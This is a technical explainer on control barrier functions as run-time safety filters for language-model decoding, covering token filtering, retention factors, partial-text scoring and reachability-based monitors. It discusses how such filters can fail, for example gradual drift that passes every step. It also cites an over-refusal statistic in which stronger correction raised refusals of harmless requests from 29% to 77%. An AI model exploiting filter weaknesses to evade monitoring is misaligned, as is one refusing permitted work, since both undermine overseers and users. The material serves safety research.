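# Discrete-time control barrier functions for language model decoding

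## Control barrier functions and how a language model writes text

A control barrier function is a tool from control engineering for keeping a machine out of dangerous states. It assigns each state a number, which is zero or higher if the state counts as safe and negative if it does not, and a rule limits how fast this number may fall. Engineers have used such functions on cars, quadrotors and walking robots. Since 2024, a few research groups have tried the same rule on language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, which write text one small piece at a time. For a language model, the state is the unfinished text instead of a machine's position and speed, and each added piece counts as one step of motion.

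### A car closing in on a slower car

*Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) works through the case of a car that comes up behind a slower one. The *state* is the quantities that describe the situation at one moment: the car's own speed v, the speed of the car ahead, and the gap D between them. The *control input* is what the controller can choose, here the force at the wheels, which speeds the car up or brakes it.

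A common driving rule sets the smallest acceptable gap, in metres, at half the speedometer reading in kilometres per hour. With speed in metres per second this becomes D ≥ 1.8v, so a natural barrier is

h = D − 1.8v.

The *safe set* contains every state with h ≥ 0. At 18 metres per second, h is 117.6 when the gap is 150 metres and −2.4 when the gap is 30 metres, which is too close. Safety over time means *forward invariance*, meaning that a system that starts in the safe set never leaves it.

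What must the controller do to secure this? Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the mathematics to the 1940s, when Nagumo proved that a set is forward invariant exactly when h is not falling at any point on the set's edge, where h = 0. A controller that acts only at the edge, however, tends to switch abruptly between doing nothing and braking hard. Some later methods went to the other extreme and forbade h to fall anywhere. Under that rule a car 150 metres behind another could never use up any of its spare distance. The modern condition lies between the two:

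rate of change of h ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the edge h is large, and it may fall quickly. Near the edge the permitted rate of fall shrinks, and at h = 0 it reaches zero, which is Nagumo's requirement. If some disturbance pushes the system outside the safe set, h is negative, −α(h) is positive, and the condition requires h to rise again.

Suppose the car ahead holds a steady 10 metres per second and α(h) = 0.1h, a value chosen for illustration. If the following car is travelling at 18 metres per second, the gap shrinks by 8 metres every second, and an acceleration a lowers h by a further 1.8a per second, so the condition is −8 − 1.8a ≥ −0.1h. With a gap of 150 metres, the condition allows any acceleration up to about 2.1 metres per second squared. With a gap of 40 metres, h is 7.6, and the following car must brake at about 4.0 metres per second squared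 or more.

A driver or an ordinary cruise controller has already proposed some input, and the condition may or may not permit it. A *safety filter* takes the proposed input u₀ and applies the closest permitted one:

choose u to minimise (u − u₀)², subject to the barrier condition.

If the driver asks for an acceleration of 1 at 150 metres, the filter changes nothing, but at 40 metres it brakes at 4.0 and no harder. For systems like this car, the condition is linear in the input, so the problem is a quadratic program, a kind of optimisation that computers can solve many times a second. With a single barrier and no limits on the input, the answer has an explicit formula.

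The guarantee requires every state to have at least one available input that satisfies the condition, and this requirement matters a good deal for text. The 2019 overview makes it part of the definition of a control barrier function. A car that can brake at no more than 3 metres per second squared has no such input in the 40-metre case above, even though h is still positive there. Ames and colleagues met a version of this problem in simulation. Their controller kept the required gap but exceeded the usual comfort limits on acceleration and braking, because nothing in the problem had bounded the wheel force. They then derived a more cautious barrier, whose safe set includes only states from which an allowed amount of braking is always enough. A function must therefore do more than correctly separate safe states from unsafe ones, because every state in the safe set must also have an available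 input that keeps the system in that set.

### Systems that move in steps

The condition above constrains h's rate of change at each instant. Its guarantee relies on a controller that computes and applies its input continuously, as *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays (2020)* notes. Suppose h = 10 and α(h) = 2h, with time in seconds. The condition then permits h to fall at 20 per second. If the controller corrects its input continuously, the permitted rate shrinks with h, and h never reaches zero. But if the controller holds its input fixed for a second, h can fall by 20 and end at −10.

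When a machine moves continuously but its computer updates only at intervals, engineers can tighten the barrier condition by a margin. *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems (2021)* derives such margins from a bound on the error that can build up between updates. Text does not change between tokens, so a condition on each token step needs no such margin.

Agrawal and Sreenath (2017), in *Discrete Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control of Discrete Systems*, carried barrier functions over to such systems and applied them to a simulated two-legged robot among moving obstacles. Zeng, Zhang and Sreenath (2020), in *Safety-Critical Model Predictive Control with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Function*, used a linear form of the condition for obstacle avoidance and simulated car racing:

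h(next) − h(now) ≥ −αh(now), with α between 0 and 1.

Here α is a plain number, the largest share of h that one step may use up. Moving h(now) to the right-hand side and writing γ for 1 − α gives

h(next) ≥ γh(now).

The *retention factor* γ is the smallest share of the current barrier value that the next step must keep. (Zeng and colleagues use γ for what is α here, and most work on language models uses one of these two notations.) If h starts at 10 and γ is 0.8, then h is at least 8 after one step, at least 6.4 after two, and at least 10 × 0.8ᵏ after k steps. This lower bound never goes below zero, so forward invariance follows. α is capped at 1 because a larger value could let a single step take away more than the whole of h.

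In the car example, the rate of change of h was linear in the input. The stepwise form instead uses the value of h one full step later, which usually is not linear in the input. As Agrawal and Sreenath found, this makes the filter a nonlinear program instead of a quadratic one, and nonlinear programs are harder to solve. This difficulty doesn't arise with a language model, because its possible next steps form a finite list. A filter can try candidates one at a time and compute h for each, although every trial takes computation.

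The choice of α also involves a trade-off, which Zeng and colleagues describe in terms of the states the system can reach in the next step. A small α keeps the system further from danger, but if α is too small, there may be no reachable state that satisfies the condition. A large α makes a permitted step easier to find, but the condition may then rule out none of the reachable states.

### The loop that produces text

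A language model works with *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given a text, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. In *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models*, Miyaoka and Inoue (2025) count six tokens in "It is a nice day.", the five words and the full stop.

The model first turns each token of the text into a vector, a list of numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of *layers*. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets each position use information from the positions before it, further operations transform each position's vector separately, and the layer adds the results to its input vectors. The vector for one token position at one layer is a *hidden state*. A simple classifier can often recover features such as sentiment or toxicity from a hidden state, even though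 people can't read its meaning directly.

From the last layer's hidden state at the last position, the model computes one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the *logits*. Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning from a control vantage point*, a guide to neural networks for control engineers, describe this final stage as a linear map plus a constant, followed by the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into positive probabilities that add up to one. Language models usually include a *temperature* T in this function:

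P[t] = exp(logit of t / T) / (sum of exp(logit of s / T) over all tokens s).

At temperature T = 1, three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0 have probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Lowering T to 0.5 concentrates more probability on the first token, giving about 87%, 12% and 2%. Raising T to 2 spreads the probability more evenly, giving about 51%, 31% and 19%.

The last operation selects a token. Greedy search always takes the most probable one. More often, the program draws a token at random according to the probabilities. It may first discard all but the k most probable tokens and rescale the probabilities of those it keeps, which is called *top-k sampling*. With k = 2 and T = 1, the three-token example becomes a draw between two tokens with probabilities of 73% and 27%. The program appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the computation on the longer text, so a reply of eleven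 tokens takes eleven passes through all the layers.

Miyaoka and Inoue split the loop into a token predictor G, which consists of the layers, the logits and the softmax, and a token selector C. Let x be the *partial text*, meaning the prompt and everything written so far, and let x⊕t stand for x with token t added. At each step, G computes the next-token probabilities P from x, C picks a token t according to P, and x⊕t becomes the partial text for the next step.

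Together G and C form a discrete-time dynamical system, with a state, a clock that counts tokens, and a rule that produces the next state from the current one. The state must be the whole text because the probabilities depend on all of it. The system is deterministic under greedy search but stochastic under random sampling, where a safety guarantee must cover every token that could be sampled.

Generating text differs from driving a car in several ways. *What's the Magic Word? (2023)*, an earlier control-theoretic study of prompting, notes that both state and time are discrete, and that the state grows with every token, whereas a car always has the same few coordinates. There is also no natural distance between two texts, and h cannot change smoothly from one to another. Text is easier in one respect, because the result of appending a given token to a given text is known exactly, while engineers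 know a car's dynamics only approximately. The uncertainty is instead in h. A car's sensors measure the gap to the next car in metres, but the "distance" of an unfinished sentence from toxicity has to come from another trained model, so the guarantee can be no better than that model's estimates.

### Three places to intervene

A controller that leaves the model's weights alone can enter this loop at the token, at the probabilities, or at the hidden states.

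A controller can override the selector's choice of token. *What's the Magic Word?* defines its control input this way. Each step adds one token to the text, and the controller either writes that token itself or lets the model choose it.

Between G and C, a controller can change the logits or the probabilities and let the selector choose the token. *Sequentially Controlled Text Generation (2023)* did this without a barrier function. Its method multiplied the probability of each of the 200 most likely next tokens by a classifier's estimate of how well the text would match a desired label. The method extended 2021 work by Yang and Klein, so adjusting probabilities at run time predates the use of barrier functions for this purpose.

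Inside G, a controller can alter the hidden states before they become logits. The same study tested a version of this based on a 2019 method by Dathathri and colleagues. This version computed how far the classifier's prediction was from the desired label, traced that error back to the hidden states, and shifted them to reduce it. *BarrierSteer (2026)* applies barrier functions to the hidden states, treating the hidden state as the system's state and using a learned safety classifier to define the safe set. In *Controllable AI*, Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) add that the layers form their own discrete-time system, nested inside the loop over tokens. The layer number serves as the time step, and the loop advances by one token only after the hidden states have passed through every layer. A controller can thus make a correction at each layer based on the hidden states there.

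### Why add a filter at run time

The usual way to make a model's output acceptable is to change the model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and further training then adjusts the language model's weights to raise the predicted ratings. Miyaoka and Inoue object that collecting the feedback takes time and money. Amo Alonso and Pavone make the more basic objection that what counts as acceptable often depends on the user, the task and the surroundings. They argue that no training procedure can list all of these in advance, so adjusting the weights cannot by itself certify behaviour in situations the training never covered. They want a mechanism that monitors and corrects the model while it runs. This is a good argument for such a mechanism, but it leaves open whether a given filter measures the right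 thing.

Control theorists studied the generation loop before anyone applied a barrier function to it. *Taming AI Bots* (2023) modelled a conversation as a discrete-time system with the user's messages as the control input, and examined when a user could make the conversation end in any chosen text. *What's the Magic Word?* also studied what a prompt can make a model write. Both analysed which text a model can produce, but this analysis does not prevent it from producing unwanted text. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the two fields, groups steering methods by whether they change the model's inputs, parameters or activations.

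In August 2024 Miyaoka and Inoue, two control engineers at Keio University in Japan, proposed the first barrier filter for a language model. Their paper, *CBF-LLM*, starts from collision avoidance, with the model corresponding to the vehicle, the growing text to its path, and undesirable content to the obstacle. They wanted an intervention whose strength an engineer could adjust, because they thought that halting generation once the text turned undesirable was too strong and would waste the model's abilities. Their filter sits between the token predictor and the token selector, needs no access to the model's weights, and removes the tokens that would break the discrete-time condition.

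## What the barrier condition demands of each new token

With the partial text x as the current state and x⊕t as the next, the discrete-time condition becomes

h(x⊕t) ≥ γh(x).

Miyaoka and Inoue (2025) apply the barrier condition in this form. If the text so far scores 0.6 and the retention factor γ is 0.5, a new token must keep the score at 0.3 or higher. As long as the current score h(x) is not negative, any token that raises it or leaves it unchanged meets the condition.

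### The guarantee and its proof

Let x₀ be the prompt and xₖ the text after k new tokens. If every token so far has met the condition, then

h(xₖ) ≥ γᵏh(x₀).

The proof is by induction. For k = 0, both sides are h(x₀). Suppose the bound holds after k tokens. The next token meets the condition, so h(xₖ₊₁) ≥ γh(xₖ). Since γ is not negative, multiplying the assumed bound by γ keeps the inequality pointing the same way, and

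h(xₖ₊₁) ≥ γh(xₖ) ≥ γ × γᵏh(x₀) = γᵏ⁺¹h(x₀).

If h(x₀) is zero or more, the right-hand side is never negative, so the text never leaves the safe set. *Safe Policy Synthesis in Multi-Agent POMDPs via Discrete-Time Barrier Functions* (Ahmadi, Singletary and colleagues, 2019) gives a proof of this kind for discrete-time systems in general and uses it to plan the actions of a team of robots.

The condition must hold at every step, including steps far from the edge of the safe set. For continuous motion, Nagumo's requirement at the edge is enough because h must pass through zero before it becomes negative. But a single token can change h from 0.6 to −0.2 without passing through zero. Ahmadi and colleagues point out that, because of such jumps, a check at the edge does not guarantee invariance in discrete time.

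The guarantee depends on three premises, one of which is a safe start, h(x₀) ≥ 0. In a chatbot, the user writes the prompt, which may have a negative score. Miyaoka and Inoue met this premise by using only test prompts whose first five tokens already had a positive score.

Another premise is that every step offers at least one allowed token, just as a car must always be able to brake hard enough. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, distinguish control invariant sets from forward invariant ones. A set is *control invariant* if some available input would keep the system inside it, and *forward invariant* if the controller in use does keep it inside. A classifier that sorts good texts from bad ones defines a safe set, but training it does not ensure that every text in the set has an allowed continuation. Until someone shows that, h is only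 a candidate for a control barrier function, and a filter needs a fallback for steps where no token is allowed.

The filter must also be able to compute h(x⊕t) for a candidate token t before committing to it. At each step, the planner of Ahmadi and colleagues predicted the state that each joint action in a finite list would lead to, discarded the actions that broke the condition, and chose the best of the rest. A token filter can do the same, but it would have to score tens of thousands of candidates to cover the whole vocabulary. A filter that tests only the most probable tokens keeps the guarantee, provided the program can select only tokens that have passed.

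*Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026), a robotics paper, also states the guarantee for a system that starts in a safe state and receives a permitted input at every step. The theorem applies only to the score and does not cover errors in it.

### Four candidates for the next word

Suppose a partial text has h(x) = 0.6, and the model is choosing among four tokens. The numbers are invented for illustration.

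| Token | Model's probability | h(x⊕t) | γ = 0 (needs 0) | γ = 0.5 (needs 0.3) | γ = 1 (needs 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.2 | 0.7 | passes | passes | passes |
| fine | 0.4 | 0.35 | passes | passes | fails |
| odd | 0.3 | 0.1 | passes | fails | fails |
| awful | 0.1 | −0.2 | fails | fails | fails |

The passing tokens account for 90% of the model's probability at γ = 0, 60% at γ = 0.5 and 20% at γ = 1. Dividing a token's new score by the old score gives the largest γ at which that token still passes. For "fine", this is 0.35 / 0.6, or about 0.58. At any higher γ, the filter removes "fine", the model's most likely token, even though the resulting text would be well inside the safe set.

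Every token the program could draw must satisfy the condition, which is much stricter than requiring it only on average. The average of the four new scores, weighted by the model's probabilities, is 0.29. At γ = 0.4 the requirement is 0.24, so the unfiltered distribution would satisfy the condition on average despite a 10% chance of drawing "awful". *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues, 2023) studies robots subject to random disturbances, where a controller can often guarantee the condition only on average. For that case, it proves an upper limit on the probability of leaving the safe set within a given number of steps.

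Miyaoka and Inoue mention a different kind of relaxation, where the sampled token has to meet the condition only with some probability δ below 1. This guarantee weakens as the text gets longer. If δ is 0.99 at each step, the guaranteed probability that all tokens in a 30-token text meet the condition is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%.

### What a blocklist already guarantees

At γ = 0 the condition reduces to h(x⊕t) ≥ 0, so the filter rejects a token if and only if the resulting text would count as unsafe. Miyaoka and Inoue call this a blacklist in their first paper and a blocklist in their second, though h scores the whole text each time rather than checking for words on a fixed list. Cosner and colleagues note the same special case for robots, where it is an ordinary constraint on the state.

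A blocklist keeps the text in the safe set without induction, because by definition it accepts only texts in that set. A larger γ can't improve on that, because when h(x) ≥ 0, the requirement γh(x) is zero or more, so any token that passes at a higher γ also passes at γ = 0. Raising γ only removes more tokens, all of which lead to texts that h counts as safe, and makes it more likely that no token is allowed. In return, it can provide margin (distance from the edge of the safe set) and warning (the filter starts rejecting tokens while the score is still positive).

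Miyaoka and Inoue argue that the barrier condition is worth having because it also removes tokens that "give the conversation a dubious tone" without immediately making the text undesirable. In their 2024 experiment, the blocklist kept the score positive but often left it close to zero. Since the score is an estimate, a text scored at 0.02 could easily be undesirable.

The best measurements in favour of keeping a margin come from robotics. Zeng and colleagues simulated a vehicle steering around a round obstacle, with a controller that planned five steps ahead. The vehicle's closest approach to the obstacle was about 1.48 metres with a retention factor of 0.9, 0.44 metres with 0.7 and 0.11 metres with 0.5. A controller with a plain distance constraint, the counterpart of a blocklist, found no solution when planning five steps ahead, and when it planned 7, 15 or 30 steps ahead, the vehicle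 grazed the obstacle.

Two differences weaken the comparison with text. First, the vehicle's early avoidance depended partly on planning, and a filter that tests one token at a time does no planning. In Zeng and colleagues' tests with a retention factor of 0.6, the vehicle turned earlier when the controller had a horizon of eight steps than when it had a horizon of one, which delayed the turn until the vehicle was near the obstacle. Second, the vehicle has momentum and needs room to turn, so distance from the obstacle is valuable whatever the driver does next. A text has no such momentum, because any token can follow any other. A low score may still make bad continuations more probable, since the model tends to continue as it began, but this doesn't follow from the barrier condition and would have to be measured for the model and scorer.

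The condition also depends on the scores of the text before and after the new token is added, while a blocklist depends only on the text after. If the scorer gives the earlier text 0.9 when 0.5 would have been right, then at γ = 0.8 the new text must score at least 0.72, and the filter may reject ordinary words because of the earlier error.

### Slow drift

The condition limits how much each token can lower the score, but the score can still fall close to zero over many tokens. If a text scores 0.9 and γ = 0.8, the next token can lower the score to 0.72 at most, so the filter rejects a token that would lower it to 0.5. But if every token lowers the score as far as it can, the score reaches 0.9 × 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.097, after ten tokens and about 0.010 after twenty. These are the lowest scores the condition allows at those points.

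At γ = 0.8, the floor halves about every three tokens. To keep half its starting value after 100 tokens, γ would have to be about 0.993, and the first token after a score of 0.9 could then lower the score by no more than 0.006. Such a filter would reject almost any decline, including the harmless dips in an ordinary sentence. With γ much below 0.993, the floor becomes indistinguishable from the blocklist's floor of zero over a reply of several hundred tokens.

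Real text need not follow this worst case, since a token can also raise h, which raises the requirement for the next token. The worst case still matters for the argument about tone. The condition can catch a single word that suddenly makes a friendly sentence hostile, but a reply that turns hostile gradually can pass at every step, because each test uses only the current score, not how far the score has already fallen.

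γ only slows drift. A blocklist allows the score to fall from 0.9 to below 0.1 in a single token, while at γ = 0.8 the same drop takes at least ten. The filter itself keeps applying the same test, so the delay is useful if something else in the system responds to it, for instance by planning several tokens ahead or alerting a person.

In *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) similarly object that a barrier filter can keep a trajectory formally safe while letting it come arbitrarily close to the threshold. They model the layers in continuous time and use a different kind of function to enforce a fixed clearance. In 150 simulated runs of a two-token toy model, with scores no higher than 0.5, the median closest approach to zero was 0.080 under a barrier filter and 0.340 under theirs. No run crossed zero under either filter, so the extra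 clearance prevented no failures in this test.

A token filter can maintain a fixed margin much more simply by keeping γ = 0 and requiring h(x⊕t) ≥ 0.2. In the four-token example, this removes "odd" and "awful" and keeps "great" and "fine", the same result as γ = 0.5. Unlike γ = 0.5, it also keeps the score at 0.2 or above throughout the text, provided the text starts there and an allowed token always exists. However, the retention factor stops large falls from high scores, which a threshold does not.

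Whether a fall in h is too large depends on the scale of h. Wang and colleagues write the condition more generally as h(next) ≥ β(h(now)), where β is an increasing function with β(0) = 0. Multiplying by γ is the simplest choice of β. Suppose another engineer squares every positive score in the example. The current text then scores 0.36 and "fine" scores about 0.12. At γ = 0.5 the next score must be at least 0.18, so "fine" now fails. The safe set, the ranking of the texts and the blocklist's decisions are all the same, but the allowed set at γ = 0.5 has changed. A retention factor of 0.5 in one experiment therefore can't be compared with 0.5 in another that uses a different score.

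### Starting from an unsafe text

Suppose the prompt already scores −0.4, perhaps because the user has written something hostile. The condition still gives a definite requirement:

| Retention factor | Lowest permitted next score | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 | 0 | the text must become safe at once |
| γ = 0.5 | −0.2 | the next token must halve the shortfall |
| γ = 1 | −0.4 | the text must not get worse |

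Because the current score is multiplied by γ, a larger γ makes the requirement stricter when the score is positive and looser when it is negative. The blocklist is therefore the most lenient setting for a safe text and the strictest for an unsafe one.

The induction proof doesn't depend on the sign of h(x₀), so the bound h(xₖ) ≥ γᵏh(x₀) also holds here. With γ = 0.5, the lowest permitted scores are −0.2, −0.1, −0.05 and so on, reaching about −0.0004 after ten tokens. They approach zero but never reach it. Ahmadi and colleagues prove this for unsafe starts in general, as does *Shield Model Predictive Path Integral* (2023), and both describe it as asymptotic convergence. A robot can keep running until the remaining shortfall is negligible, but a reply has a last token, and the text may still be slightly unsafe at that point. When γ = 1, the bound stays at h(x₀), so it doesn't guarantee any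 progress.

Recovery also needs a stronger assumption than staying safe. Wang and colleagues require a permitted input only at safe states, while Cosner and colleagues require one at every state, including unsafe ones. At γ = 0, this would mean that every unsafe text has some single token that makes it safe, which is hard to believe of a paragraph of insults. A weaker condition, such as γ = 0.8, is easier to meet but leaves the text unsafe for longer. The proof doesn't require the same γ for safe and unsafe texts, so a filter could use a different value for each.

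### Why α has opposite meanings in different papers

Some of the disagreement is only about notation. Some papers use a symbol for the share of h that a step may lose, others for the share it must keep, and either share may be written as α or γ.

| Work | Symbol | What it stands for | Value that gives a blocklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | γ | share lost | 1 |
| *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* | γ | share lost | 1 |
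| Cosner and colleagues | α | share kept | 0 |
| Miyaoka and Inoue, 2024 | α | share lost | 1 |
| Miyaoka and Inoue, 2025 | γ | share kept | 0 |

Miyaoka and Inoue changed convention between their two papers, which left some errors in the second. The 2025 paper advises against γ = 1, saying it is equivalent to the blocklist, but the blocklist corresponds to α = 1 in the earlier paper and γ = 0 in the new notation. The 2025 paper also reports an experiment on blocks of three tokens with "α = 0.8", although the algorithm takes γ as its setting, so the retention factor may have been 0.2 or 0.8. In the 2024 paper, the formula for the filter has the inequality sign reversed, but the step-by-step algorithm that follows has the correct sign.

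The remaining disagreement comes from the sign of h. Miyaoka and Inoue (2024) call α = 1 the mildest setting and α = 0 the strictest. *BarrierSteer*, which corrects hidden states, also uses α for a permitted rate of loss, yet describes a larger α as a stronger correction. Both descriptions are correct. Miyaoka and Inoue are describing text that is still safe, where a larger α permits a larger fall in h. *BarrierSteer* intervenes when h is already negative, where the same inequality requires h to rise, and a larger α requires a larger rise. At h = −0.4, α = 0.01 requires an increase of 0.004 and α = 1 requires an increase of 0.4. The experimental results are consistent with this explanation. On a small Qwen model, raising α from 0.01 to 1 cut the success rate of attacks tailored to the defended model from 24.8% to 2.7%, and raised the refusal rate on harmless requests from 29% to 77%.

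## Scoring unfinished text for safety

The score h for a text usually comes from a *classifier*, a model that estimates the probability that a text belongs to some category, such as toxic writing. The simplest way to turn a classifier into a barrier is to subtract its output from a threshold:

h(x) = threshold − toxicity(x).

Singh and colleagues define their barrier as a threshold minus the text's toxicity. With a threshold of 0.5, a text with toxicity 0.2 scores 0.3, and one with toxicity 0.7 scores −0.2.

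Miyaoka and Inoue wanted positive text, which is a stricter goal than inoffensive text. They used a sentiment classifier based on RoBERTa, a language model suited to analysing text. It gives three probabilities that add up to one: s₊ for positive, s₀ for neutral and s₋ for negative. Their barrier is

h(x) = s₊(x) − max(s₋(x), s₀(x)).

A text with s₊ = 0.6, s₀ = 0.3 and s₋ = 0.1 scores 0.3. The score is above zero exactly when "positive" is the most probable label, so neutral text falls outside the safe set. A bland text with s₊ = 0.3, s₀ = 0.6 and s₋ = 0.1 scores −0.3, the same as a hostile text with s₊ = 0.3, s₀ = 0.1 and s₋ = 0.6.

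Miyaoka and Inoue expect the sign of such a function to separate desirable from undesirable text, and its size to show how desirable the text is. Training on category labels mainly helps with the sign. If a classifier is 99% sure that one text is mildly rude and 70% sure that another is a threat, the threat gets the better score. The size of h therefore reflects the classifier's confidence more than the severity of the text, yet the retention factor acts on that size.

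### Fragments and inherited labels

The RoBERTa classifier was trained on whole texts, but a filter applies it to fragments. Miyaoka and Inoue warn that the classifier may be accurate on "It is a nice day." and inaccurate on "It is a". They also give the example "You are clumsy, but you have high aspirations!" The first three words are an insult, so a filter that tests every token may remove "clumsy" before the compliment can follow. They address this by scoring several tokens at once. This works only if the block includes the words that soften the insult, and the blocks in their experiment were three tokens long, too short to reach from "clumsy" to "high aspirations".

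Mistaking the start of a harmful response for safe text is more dangerous than the opposite error. The first words of a recipe for poison can look like those of any other recipe. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) describes an "inherent gap" between training a moderation model on complete responses and applying it to partial ones. A monitor trained for partial text came close to the performance of full-text classifiers (95% or better) after seeing, on average, the first 18% of a response's tokens.

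Training on fragments requires labels for them, and having people label every prefix of every response would be very expensive. The usual shortcut is to give each prefix the label of the whole response, without marking where any harm begins. *BarrierSteer* does this with hidden states, so an unsafe response of 200 tokens yields 200 examples labeled unsafe, including those from a harmless opening such as "Sure, I can help with that".

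Suppose the same prompt and opening occur in 400 training responses, of which 300 turn out unsafe. The classifier must give all 400 identical prefixes the same score, and under the standard loss for estimating probabilities, the best score is a 75% chance of "unsafe". Inherited labels therefore train the classifier to predict how likely the full response is to be unsafe. This prediction is based on the training responses, so if a different model wrote them, the 75% may be wrong for the model that the filter controls.

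The training loss also affects what the score means. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes classifiers that monitor a chatbot's output as it appears. Their training mixes two objectives. One makes every token position predict the label of the full sequence, and the other uses the highest probability of harm so far. A running maximum suits a system that stops at the first alarm, but it would make a poor barrier where text must be able to become safe again, because h could never rise.

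Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, also use one label for a whole exchange between user and model. They average the classifier's raw scores over a sliding window of tokens, and weight the loss towards the tokens that matter most for recognising harm. Their classifier can therefore confidently score a prefix as harmless even if the text becomes harmful later, so the score is closer to describing the text so far.

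### Three questions about an unfinished text

A safety score can answer three different questions, and the answers often disagree.

| Unfinished reply | Is it bad now? | Will it probably end badly? | Can it still be kept safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are clumsy" | somewhat | depends on the model | yes |
| "Sure, here is how to rob the shop:" | hardly | yes | yes |
| Complete instructions for building a bomb | yes | yes | no |

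Whether a text is already bad depends only on the text, but whether it will probably end badly also depends on the model that continues it. Whether it can still be kept safe depends on what the controller is allowed to do. A controller that can write any token could make the second reply safe by adding a refusal, but one limited to the model's 30 most probable tokens might find none that begins a refusal.

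Barrier theory requires knowing whether unfinished text can be kept safe, because every text in the safe set must have an allowed continuation. A toxicity score for the current text does not measure whether such a continuation exists.

### The value function

Let r(y) be 1 if a complete text y is safe and 0 if it is not. The *value function* V(x) is the probability that the partial text x ends as a safe complete text if the unmodified model continues it:

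V(x) = sum over all complete texts y of Pr(y given x) × r(y).

Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, define V this way and use it to filter tokens. V has a property that ordinary toxicity scores lack. Group the complete texts by the first token t that the model adds to x. The model picks t with probability P[t] and then continues from x⊕t, so Pr(y given x) = P[t] × Pr(y given x⊕t). Substituting this into the definition gives

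The value V(x) of an unfinished text x is the average of the values V(x⊕t) after adding one more token t, weighted by each token's probability P[t]: V(x) = sum over t of P[t] × (sum over y of Pr(y given x⊕t) × r(y)) = sum over t of P[t] × V(x⊕t).

The average of V over the model's next tokens therefore equals V's current value, which makes V a *martingale*. P must be the distribution the program samples from, including any effect of temperature or top-k sampling.

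In the earlier four-token example, "great", "fine", "odd" and "awful" had probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. If V after these tokens is 0.95, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the current value must be 0.19 + 0.36 + 0.24 + 0.01 = 0.80. The classifier scores in that example averaged 0.29 after a current score of 0.6, which would be impossible for a value function.

Since V(x) is an average of the values V(x⊕t), at least one possible token has V(x⊕t) ≥ V(x). With the barrier h = V − c, where the threshold c is above zero, that token gives h(x⊕t) ≥ h(x) ≥ γh(x) whenever h(x) ≥ 0, which satisfies the barrier condition for every γ from 0 to 1. If V is exact, every unfinished text in the safe set therefore has an allowed token, although the filter must search far enough to find it. V is either 0 or 1 for a complete text, so a filter that keeps V at or above c through the last token guarantees a safe complete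 text, however small c is.

In practice V has to be estimated. The direct method is to let the model finish the text many times and count the safe endings. Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, did this after every sentence for four reasoning models, which write out their deliberations before answering. In one example, a small DeepSeek model had a 70% chance of complying with a harmful request if it began with "Okay, so I need to" and a 40% chance if it began with "Alright, so I need to". A toxicity classifier would find no relevant difference between the two. Some of the gap may be noise, since an estimate from 10 to 30 continuations has a standard error of roughly 9 to 16 percentage points when the probability is near 50%. The method is much too slow for a filter, because a run on one model and one dataset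 took between 4 and 40 hours.

A less compute-intensive method is to train a *probe*, a small classifier that takes the model's hidden states as input. Einbinder and colleagues sampled 16 or 24 responses to each of 5,000 prompts from the model they wanted to control, and gave every token its response's label. Because the responses came from that model, the labels are informative about that model's V.

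The probe's output is still not quite V. Unsafe responses were rare, so Einbinder and colleagues gave them a weight of 0.7 in training and safe ones 0.3. Under the standard loss, these weights alone would turn a true 0.8 probability of a safe response into an estimate of about 0.63. The averaging identity allows a partial check without labels, which compares the current estimate with the average estimate over the next tokens. The check is only partial because a function that gives every text the same value also passes.

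### BRT-Align

In *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, Karnik and Bansal (2025) ask whether an unfinished text can still be kept safe. They use reachability analysis, which control engineers use to find every state from which a system will fail whatever the controller does. These states form the *backward reachable tube*, which gives their method, BRT-Align, its name.

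Their score for the text so far is 0.5 minus the probability that it is offensive, as estimated by a RoBERTa classifier trained on about 58 million tweets. For each continuation, they take the lowest score along the way. The value of a partial text is the highest such minimum a controller could achieve, so a value above zero means some intervention keeps the text safe throughout.

Karnik and Bansal trained a narrower function than this definition describes. They left out the controller and assumed greedy search, so each partial text has only one continuation, and the text's value is the lowest score that continuation reaches. The trained function therefore predicts whether the model will produce offensive text without intervention, but not whether a controller could prevent it.

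They trained two versions, which differ in their targets. Suppose the scores after four successive tokens are 0.3, 0.2, −0.1 and 0.4. RL-BRT-Align learns the lowest score from each position onward, so its targets are roughly −0.1, −0.1, −0.1 and 0.4. The exact target comes from a recursion that works backwards from the last token:

value(now) = 0.01 × score(now) + 0.99 × min(score(now), value(next)).

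Sample-BRT-Align uses the final score, 0.4, as the target at every position, so its labels are also inherited. By contrast, RL-BRT-Align counts the sentence about clumsiness as a failure if "You are clumsy" scores below zero, even though the sentence ends kindly. Any error the tweet classifier makes on a fragment also enters RL-BRT-Align's targets.

On Llama2-7b, RL-BRT-Align flagged 98.5% of the unsafe completions and passed 75.0% of the safe ones. Sample-BRT-Align flagged 96.0% and passed 84.0%. These are strong results for a small network that uses only one hidden state, but false alarms would be common in practice. About 14% of Llama2-7b's replies to prompts from BeaverTails, a collection of harmful requests, were unsafe. At that rate, RL-BRT-Align would raise about three false alarms for every two correct alarms.

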